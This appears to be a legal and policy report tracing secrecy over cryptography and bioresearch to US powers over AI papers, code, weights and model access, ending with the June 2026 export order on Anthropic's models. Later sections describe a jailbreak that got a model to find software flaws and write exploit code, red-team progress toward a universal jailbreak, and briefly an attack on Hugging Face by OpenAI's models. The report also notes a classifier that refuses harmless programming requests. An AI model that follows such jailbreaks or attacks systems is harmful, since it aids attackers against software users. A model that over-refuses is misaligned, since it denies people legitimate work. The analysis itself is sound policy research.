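Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called Davida's order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material was already in the open literature. He had approved the Seattle order himself after his reviewers disagreed. He had concluded that patent and export law gave him too little power over research, and he wanted authority over cryptography like that the Atomic Energy Commission had held over nuclear information. In October 1978 he gave the first press interview by any NSA director and asked academics for a "dialogue". He repeated the appeal in a public speech the following January.

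He was worried partly because encryption equipment stays in service for decades, and in 1982 the government was still using some from soon after the Second World War. An academic paper could expose weaknesses in such machines or help foreign governments build codes that the NSA couldn't break. Hellman replied that the most computerised country in the world had the most to lose from weak encryption, and that other countries had the expertise to build strong systems anyway.

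Officials could also restrict research through its funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of American computer science, had been sending cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment. In August 1980 it told Adleman that it would not pay for parts of his project, and Inman explained that the NSA wanted to fund the work itself. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he didn't know what would happen if it tried to classify his results. The NSF funded him in December, but he had to report any results that might need classifying and then wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing them. MIT rejected the same wording for Rivest's grant and negotiated a different version, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA and other experts for comment at the same time.

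By this time the American Council on Education had set up a Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review of all cryptography papers, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return them promptly, with reasons for any proposed change "to the extent feasible". An author who objected could go to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or follow the advice.

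Davida, a member, voted against the plan because he expected a voluntary system to lead to a compulsory one. According to Wallerstein, the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982 and had found security problems in only two, both of which were settled to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein does not specify what the authors changed. Since the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, many researchers must have cooperated.

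The NSA was still dissatisfied, mainly because review was voluntary and a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might be published without it. The arrangement seems to have faded during the 1980s as the field grew and drew in more companies, foreign universities and people who had never agreed to any review. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, obtained a copy and posted it on the internet.

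### How a patent secrecy order works

The Patent Office issued the orders on Davida and the Seattle inventors under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which is still in force. Its staff screen new applications and show the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If the head of an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. While the order lasts, the office neither publishes the application nor grants a patent.

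The US Patent and Trademark Office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) lists three types of secrecy order. The mildest prohibits disclosures that would be illegal exports but allows patent applications in certain countries. A stricter type requires the inventor to handle classified technical data in the application like any other classified material. The third is a general order for all other cases.

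Each secrecy order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it any number of times by declaring that the national interest still requires it. An inventor can petition to disclose the invention or to have the order removed, but the Patent Office forwards the petition to a defence agency, which decides it. The U.S. Code also allows an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. An order on radar-absorbing tiles, issued in 1963, stayed in force until 1975, although the Air Force had declassified the tiles in 1970.

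An inventor under a secrecy order can claim compensation from the agency for the damage the order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention, and can sue if the offer is too low. Few inventors collect. The House Committee on Government Operations found that the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand secrecy orders requested, and had denied ten of them. Agencies argued that inventors lost nothing if the military was the only possible buyer and decided not to buy. Large companies did better. International Telephone and Telegraph, for example, settled over a radar patent for $1 million plus yearly licence fees.

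FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, counts 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of the new orders, and the NSA requested two. *Your patent sucks*, a video on patent law, puts the latest total at 6,543. It also counts 18 new orders in fiscal 2025 on inventions in which the government had no stake, which officials call "John Doe" orders. As of 2007, nobody had successfully challenged their constitutionality in court, according to *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2007* (Aftergood, 2007). The government has sometimes avoided a ruling by giving way. When a married couple sued in 2014 over two orders on their defence against heat-seeking missiles, the government lifted the orders and paid them $63,000 before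 trial.

These powers apply only to inventors who ask for a patent. Inman said Davida would have faced no secrecy order if he had simply published in a journal. An AI lab can avoid the Act even more easily, because it can keep a training method as a trade secret and never file. Researchers also don't need the Patent Office's approval to put a paper or a set of weights online.

### Directive 189 and the H5N1 papers

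Wallerstein wrote his history for a National Academies panel on the wider dispute over scientific secrecy. The panel found in 1982 that the Soviet Union was acquiring a good deal of American technology but that very little of it came from open university research. Three years later President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which largely adopted the panel's approach. Under the directive, fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires an agency to control federally funded research of this kind, the agency must classify it. Agencies are not supposed to restrict the publication of unclassified results from such research, except where a statute provides for it.

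Under the directive, an agency that expects dangerous results should classify the project before it starts, so that the scientists know the terms when they accept the funding. This works badly when the danger becomes apparent only at the end, as it did with bird flu research.

In 2011 two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health altered the H5N1 influenza virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to learn whether it could cause a pandemic and which mutations health officials should watch for. Fouchier described his main result at a conference in Malta before the teams submitted their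 papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the work. The board had never made such a request before and had no power to enforce it. The scientists and the journals cooperated at first. The journals held the papers, and in January 2012 leading influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments, which they extended to a year.

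The journals never redacted the papers. Health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks needed the details, and nobody could devise a workable way to share them with only the right people. In February a World Health Organization meeting recommended publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June. The Dutch government had meanwhile insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript abroad, and he applied for one under protest.

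So an unclassified paper from a public grant spent about six months in the middle category that the directive was meant to rule out. Classification would hardly have solved the problem, since the American government could not easily classify work that Dutch scientists had done in Rotterdam and already discussed in public. It had more control over future experiments. In October 2014 it stopped funding new work of this kind on influenza and two other viruses, and the pause lasted until December 2017.

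### Where AI resembles these cases

Scarce inputs, such as fissile material, explain much of the record of nuclear restrictions. Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. The comparison is reasonable for training frontier models, because few organisations have enough chips, but it is weaker for research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out around half of the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. In this respect AI research is closer to cryptography, although large-scale experiments are easier to detect.

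Chip controls are also less complete than plutonium controls. They can delay a rival's training run, but they do much less to stop the rival from using a model it has stolen or downloaded, because the copied weights are already trained.

Officials' power over universities came mostly from public funding. The NSF could attach a 60-day wait to a grant, and the National Institutes of Health could cut off funding. University AI researchers with federal grants are in a similar position, though Directive 189 gives them some protection. The directive doesn't protect a frontier lab that pays for its own research, because proprietary research isn't fundamental research. However, ordinary classification normally applies to private work only when the government has some ownership or control of it. Unless Congress passed an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act, officials would have to rely on export rules,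 contracts or persuasion.

The success of voluntary review depends partly on how many people could make the same discovery. Wallerstein recognised that cryptography in 1981 was unusually well suited to it, because the field had a few dozen researchers who mostly knew one another, few troublesome papers, and an agency that understood the subject at least as well as they did. Scher puts the number of people relevant to frontier AI development at thousands or tens of thousands. The NSA could read 46 manuscripts, but no agency could review the whole AI literature as closely. Reviewing only a handful of frontier labs would be more practical, and might work for a while on results that only those labs can produce.

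Even then, secrecy can't stop others from making the same discovery. Academics found public-key cryptography within a few years although GCHQ kept its own discovery secret, much as OpenAI and Anthropic each arrived at the cryptography findings of 2026. A rival can also infer secret work from a halt in publication, as Flyorov did. If several labs stopped publishing on a subject at once, their competitors would probably notice sooner than he did, because they read the literature constantly, now with the help of software.

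The prospect of a court challenge has restrained officials more than court rulings have. The government dropped the *Progressive* case before an appeal court ruled and withdrew the secrecy order on Davida within about two months, so it remains uncertain how far the government may restrain private researchers. Most people who receive an order obey it, and contesting one is expensive. *The Progressive* spent about $250,000 on its defence, according to the House Committee on Government Operations, and did not recover it. A frontier lab could easily pay that much, but unlike the magazine, it may have government contracts and export licences to lose.

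## What US law allows against papers, code, model weights and model access

A frontier lab fighting a ban on publishing would rely mainly on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. American judges are more suspicious of a ban imposed before publication, called a prior restraint, than of a penalty imposed afterward, because a ban can keep the public from ever seeing what the government objects to.

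### What the government must prove to stop a publication

The Supreme Court established in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) that the government generally may not block publication in advance. Officials had used a state law against public nuisances to close a Minneapolis newspaper that accused them of protecting gangsters. The Court struck down the law 5–4 and described preventing such restraints as the First Amendment's chief purpose. It allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

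In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three, fifteen days after a judge had first ordered the *Times* to stop. In a short joint opinion, the Court said that there is a heavy presumption against any prior restraint and that the government had not overcome it. Lawyers usually quote the test from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which one other justice joined. Stewart would have required proof that publication was sure to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice William Brennan wanted proof of something comparable to endangering a ship already at sea.

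Stewart's test lacks the authority of a majority opinion, but lower courts use it, and most AI research would be hard to suppress under it. A paper on cheaper training might help a hostile state build a better model a year later, but any harm the state did with that model would be neither certain nor immediate, and would depend on several later decisions by other people. A paper with a working method for breaking the encryption that banks use would come much closer to meeting the test.

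The government has to meet the test even when a document is classified. As Mark and Scher point out, the Pentagon Papers were classified, and the government still had to ask a court to stop the newspapers from publishing them. People who have signed secrecy agreements with the government have less protection. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Court awarded the government the profits from a book that a former CIA officer had published without submitting it for the review he had promised to accept. The same reasoning would apply to lab employees with security clearances, at least for what they learn in government work.

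### Classifying research and licensing models

In their September 2025 paper, Mark and Scher examine two kinds of law that Congress might pass. One would let agencies classify AI research even when it was done outside the government, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons. The other would require developers to get a licence before training a model, releasing its weights or selling access to it, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. They expect classification to face a much heavier burden in court than licensing.

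Classification would forbid researchers to publish specific ideas, so the government would have to meet something like Stewart's test. University researchers would have the best claim to protection, while a company's research might get less. The government's main difficulty would be proving the danger. In the *Progressive* case, the only one to test the born-secret rule against a publisher, nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher wrote that AI had not yet demonstrated anything comparable, so a judge might find the danger speculative. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 gives the government more evidence, but that harm came from running models. The government would still have to connect a harm to the publication of a particular paper.

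The government may face a lighter burden in defending a licensing system because officials apply known standards to a product instead of banning an idea. The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Mark and Scher read it to mean that courts can uphold such a system if it has clear standards, produces prompt decisions, lets applicants go to court and makes the government justify a refusal.

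The government then needs a stronger justification if the rule targets what people say. In Mark and Scher's example, a ban on showing cannabis in public service announcements is content-based, so the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A ban on broadcasting any public service announcement after 10 p.m. is content-neutral and needs only a substantial connection to an important interest. A test of whether a model will break into computers on its own looks content-neutral, but a test of whether it will write instructions for a biological weapon examines the text itself, so a court might well call it content-based.

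Mark and Scher think that a licensing law could pass even the stricter standard. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid an American group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to organisations on its terrorist list, without proof that an attack was near. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the law in *Holder* covered help given in coordination with listed organisations, whereas a developer that releases a model offers it to everyone.

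Congress would also have to pass such a law first. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear authority from Congress before deciding questions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher found no agency with clear power to restrict open weights or model access, or to classify AI research. They thought the Defense Production Act, a law for securing military supplies, would be a risky substitute.

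A new agency would also be slow to make rules. White House reviewers can take up to 90 days over a proposed rule, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and a second review can take 90 more. Together these steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule, and frontier labs often release a new model in less time. Rules that concern military or foreign affairs can skip public comment.

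### Whether code and weights count as speech

The First Amendment applies only if the government is restricting speech, and a scientific paper is plainly speech. The leading case on code was brought by Daniel Bernstein, the Berkeley student whose encryption program the government treated as a weapon. He had described his method, Snuffle, in a paper, in source code (the form of a program that people write and read) and in plain English instructions. The State Department at first told him he needed a licence to export any of them, and dropped its claim to the paper only after he sued. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the trial judge's 1997 injunction also protected anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish the program.

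The government appealed and lost 2–1 in the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. Bernstein's code was under four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything as it stood, because he had left out a necessary component. The government argued that it was regulating the code's function, not its expression. The judges replied that speech doesn't lose its protection because it also has some practical function.

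They found that the licensing system lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. The rules also set no real limits on the officials' discretion. The dissenting judge thought that most people who export encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it, so exporting it is more like conduct than speech.

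The majority called its ruling narrow, and in September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, credits its challenges to the encryption rules with helping to establish that "code is speech", and argues that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same concerns. Other courts have accepted part of that principle. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that source code is protected speech but that judges should also consider what the code does. The next year another appeals court upheld an order barring a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

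Model weights are harder to defend as speech. Mark and Scher argue that engineers read and discuss training algorithms, whereas nobody exchanges ideas through billions of separate numbers. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine can run. The Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code because Bernstein's case didn't involve any, although Mark and Scher state that the court refused to protect it. A university team that publishes weights so that others can check its findings could reasonably argue that they are part of its scientific report, but a company releasing a commercial model would find that harder to argue.

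The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether software or a model's answers are speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, because the user means to say something and readers have a right to receive it. They expect courts not to treat the model as a speaker with its own rights.

### How export control reaches information

Export control is the tool the government has used against AI models. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that the State Department controls weapons and related technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most commercial AI falls under the EAR.

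The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude unclassified technology and software that anyone may obtain and pass on. Posting something on a public website is enough to qualify, according to SLAC's *Publicly Available*, guidance from a national laboratory at Stanford. The exclusion also covers drafts that authors send to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers and conference organisers, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Most open-source software needs no export licence for the same reason, as the Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* explains.

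BIS also excludes the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Like Directive 189, this helps universities more than labs that keep their results secret. The exclusion doesn't cover controlled technology that researchers receive to do the work.

The exclusions for publication and research are regulations, and Commerce has made exceptions to them. It still controls some published encryption software and certain files for making guns that have been posted online. Commerce could try to add an exception for training code or weights without new legislation, though it would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

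If no exclusion applies, the lawyer asks whether the lab is exporting anything. Sending an item abroad by any means, including email, is an export. Releasing source code or technology, but not object code, to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*. A release can be an inspection, a conversation or a written exchange, according to BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, so an engineer might make one by explaining technology at a whiteboard. US citizens, permanent residents and recognised refugees don't count as foreign persons. For everyone else, the EAR treat the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, whereas the ITAR count every country where the person has held either, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

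Whether an export requires a licence depends on whether the item is on Commerce's control list, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Cremean finds that the list's controls on AI software have been few and narrow. A lab could therefore explain a new technique to most of its foreign staff without a licence, unless Commerce changed the list or wrote to the lab to require one.

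### The short life of the rule on model weights

Commerce changed the list in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned the export of AI chips, also required developers to get a licence before exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, an amount few developers could afford. The rule didn't cover open weights, because published technology isn't subject to the EAR.

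Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (30 June 2026) still described this as a policy of non-enforcement, which suggests that the rule had not been formally repealed. In practice, companies did not generally need a licence for weights, though Commerce could still require a single company to get one.

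### How a letter can bind one company

The EAR require licences for exports that might serve certain dangerous purposes, such as chemical weapons or the work of Chinese or Russian military intelligence. They already let BIS tell a particular company, through an is-informed letter, that its exports carry too great a risk of this and will need a licence. The company must comply once it receives the letter, and deliberate violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison. BIS doesn't have to consult the public or publish the letter. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment going to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Nvidia received one about its best AI chips in August 2022, six weeks before Commerce issued a general rule.

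Commerce stretched this power in two ways in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic. It based a worldwide licence requirement on provisions about the military intelligence services of specific countries, a step for which Mayer Brown could find no precedent. It also treated API access to a model as an export. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS had told companies that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which implies that it lacks that power now. This is only modest evidence, since legislators sometimes write laws just to remove doubt.

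*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal authority for the letter plausible. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that access is an export. The official definition of a release supports this view, because someone who uses a hosted model sees its answers but never its weights or code. The essay also suggests that the exclusion for published software might free Anthropic from the order, but that seems doubtful because Anthropic's customers never receive a copy of the model that they could pass on.

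If a court did decide that such a letter restrains speech, the letter's form would make it harder to defend. A letter sets no public standard for approval, and Congress has exempted these export decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. The Ninth Circuit objected to much the same things in *Bernstein*. Mark and Scher's argument for a lighter burden depends on a licensing system with safeguards that export control largely lacks.

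### Controlled information in a model's answers

Even if access to a model is not an export, some of its answers may be. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the rules cover information because of its content, whether an engineer or a model produced it. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several kinds of weapon. Working with an ITAR specialist, it judged that every model produced information that the ITAR probably control in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions and didn't try to get around the models' safeguards. They didn't build anything to check whether the answers were right, so the test doesn't show how dangerous the answers are.

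The developer probably counts as the exporter when a user abroad receives such an answer, because it decides who may use the model and what safeguards to install. Civil penalties for illegal exports don't require intent, so a developer might be liable even if the user had tricked the model. The developer could often argue that the answer repeats published material. But a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and an answer to one customer is not a publication. Checking an answer can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can lie about. A developer that blocked every doubtful subject would make its model much less useful for ordinary engineering and research.

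Labs have a similar problem with foreign employees who use unreleased models, which may be more capable and have fewer safeguards. Like defence contractors, labs can log what staff ask, screen who has access and train employees in the rules. Just Security reports that neither the State nor the Commerce Department has issued authoritative guidance on model outputs. If its reading of the law is right, most frontier developers are probably already breaking export rules, which would give officials considerable leverage over any lab they wanted to pressure.

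### One training method, five choices

Suppose a lab in California finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power. Some of the team are Chinese and Indian citizens on work visas, and the lab has not signed a secrecy agreement with the government. In the table, "settled" means the text of the law gives a fairly clear answer, "arguable" means competent lawyers could argue either side, and "untested" means no court has decided a similar case.

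| What the lab wants to do | Does it need a licence today? | Could an is-informed letter stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a paper | No (settled) | Probably not (untested) |
| Post the training code | No, if it contains no encryption (settled) | Perhaps (untested) |
| Release weights trained with the method | No, if anyone may pass them on (settled) | Perhaps, more easily than code (untested) |
| Sell access to the model | No, on BIS's older opinions (arguable since June 2026) | Perhaps (arguable) |
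| Keep the method in-house | No, for most foreign staff (settled) | Yes for foreign staff (arguable); no for American staff (settled) |

A paper is the safest thing for the lab to publish. The EAR cover the method as proprietary technology until publication, but no longer apply once anyone can read it. A letter forbidding publication would therefore conflict with Commerce's regulations as well as with the Pentagon Papers case. The government could ask a judge for an injunction, but it would have to explain why cheaper training threatens immediate and irreparable harm. If the lab applied for a patent first, the government could block publication much more easily with a secrecy order.

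Posting the code is nearly as safe. The most likely threat is a new exception like the one for gun files, which the government would defend by pointing to what the code does. The DVD case suggests this argument can work, but the program there unlocked the discs itself, whereas the training code would do nothing harmful until someone spent a great deal of money on computing.

The government would have a better case that it was regulating a tool if it restricted weights, because anyone who downloads them can use the model immediately. The exclusion from the EAR covers only things that people may pass on without restriction, so a licence that limited redistribution might bring the weights back under the regulations.

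Customers with access to the model could benefit from the method without learning it, so Commerce would have little reason to restrict access if it wanted to keep the method itself from foreigners. It would be more likely to restrict access because of what the model could do, and its power to do so would depend on whether access counts as an export.

Even keeping the method in-house, which looks like the most cautious option, leaves the lab exposed to the deemed-export rule. No entry on the control list appears to cover general training methods, so staff could keep discussing the method for now. If the government sent a letter requiring a licence, the lab would have to exclude its Chinese and Indian researchers from meetings about the method or wait for permission, even if one of them had invented it. The lab could argue that conversations between scientists are also speech, and the withdrawn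 *Bernstein* opinion supports that argument. Export law gives the government no way to stop the lab's American staff from using the method.

The lab could avoid the deemed-export problem by publishing the method, because foreign employees may read whatever the public can. Export control therefore gives the government more power over a method the lab keeps secret than over one it publishes. A government that wanted to contain the method would have to be careful about sending a letter, since a lab that could no longer use half its team might decide it had less to lose by publishing.

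## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models and government review of releases

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an is-informed letter to force Anthropic to withdraw two models it had released three days earlier. Within two weeks the White House had also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. By August officials had written a framework for reviewing new models but declined to publish it.

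### Mythos Preview and the executive order of 2 June

Anthropic was the first to restrict this technology. In early April it announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected companies and agencies, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. According to AI Law Wiki's *News White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos 2026* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser during testing. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the fallout "could be severe".

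Mythos also changed the White House's attitude. The administration took office promising to leave AI companies alone, but by early May it was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 30 April officials told Anthropic that they opposed its plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. Anthropic held back at first, but *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15+ countries* (Bellan, 2026) reports that on 2 June the company announced an expansion to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. It is unclear whether officials had dropped their objection by then.

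President Trump signed an executive order on AI security the same day. The order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the NSA director to decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. It also tells agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier version reportedly set the period at 90 days, but officials shortened it after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

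Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. This disclaimer applies only to that section and doesn't affect officials' powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also denies companies any right to enforce the order in court. Commerce could therefore demand an export licence ten days later without formally breaking the president's order.

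### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company disabled both models for all customers that night but kept its other models available.

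The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic closed them to Americans too because it couldn't tell its users apart. The order took effect immediately, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A payment card or an internet address shows roughly where a customer is, but the ban depended on citizenship, so it covered a German engineer working in Ohio. Checking was even harder for business customers, whose software sends requests on behalf of people Anthropic never deals with. Leaving the models running while engineers built a nationality check would have risked penalties for illegal exports.

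Rozenshtein points out that a control like this one, which covers employees, could keep a lab's foreign researchers away from the model when the lab needs them to repair it, an effect the government may not have wanted. Albergotti thought that applying the same rule to other labs might make frontier development unprofitable, or even illegal, because so many of the people who do it are foreign.

Anthropic complied with the order but protested it publicly. The court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech. According to Mayer Brown, the company had used Fable 5, has employees in Canada, and argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, so there was little left for a court to block.

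### What the government and Anthropic disputed

Outsiders had to judge the order mostly from second-hand accounts. Three days after the letter, Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that many of these accounts came from people with a stake in how the public understood the order.

The main dispute was over a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, he described a grave weakness that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the flaws were minor, already known, and within the reach of other public models.

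Anthropic gave more detail on 30 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, had prompted Fable 5 into identifying a number of software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, a fact Anthropic had left out of its first statement. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

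These tests are the best public evidence on how serious the jailbreak was, although Anthropic ran them and had a lot to gain from the result. If the results are accurate, the demonstration gave attackers nothing new. The tests don't rule out that a more determined user could have taken the same technique further.

There was other evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were imperfect. On the day of its release, Xander Davies, who leads safeguard testing at Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote that his team had got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours. He also reported "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) linked the order to his remarks, but Anthropic attributes it to Amazon's report. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the US Commerce Department's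 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had refused to act. Sacks said that officials asked it to repair the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. Fortune (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had several calls with senior officials after Amazon raised the alarm, but it is not publicly known what, if anything, he turned down. Anthropic argued on 12 June that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model, so it may well have declined to withdraw Fable 5 while disputing that there was much to repair. It later trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocked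 Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic was evidently able to fix the problem within weeks, but this doesn't show how it responded when officials first asked.

China's role is the most poorly supported part of the story. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported from one unnamed source that officials had acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Fortune relays a further claim from Semafor, where Albergotti is an editor, that the government suspected the group had used the jailbreak Amazon found. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company and that it prohibits use of its products from China. The letter cited a rule about foreign military intelligence, but Commerce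 would have needed such a ground whether or not it suspected a particular group.

Some observers suspected that the order was retaliation. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over contract terms, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government also reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Its request to OpenAI later that month weakens this explanation, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration. But the government made that request before OpenAI's launch, while the order Anthropic received was binding and came after its own launch.

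### How Commerce lifted the controls

The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. These partners were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and the exemption covered their foreign employees as well as Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 remained under export control.

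Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes some sense if officials cared mainly about who was using a model, because Anthropic could name every Mythos 5 customer but had opened Fable 5 to the public. Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

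Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. At the same time, Anthropic said it would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research. Anthropic describes these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Lutnick's letter suggests that some promises of this kind helped to get the controls lifted.

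The settlement also inconvenienced customers, because the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set its safeguards to refuse many requests that were probably safe.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

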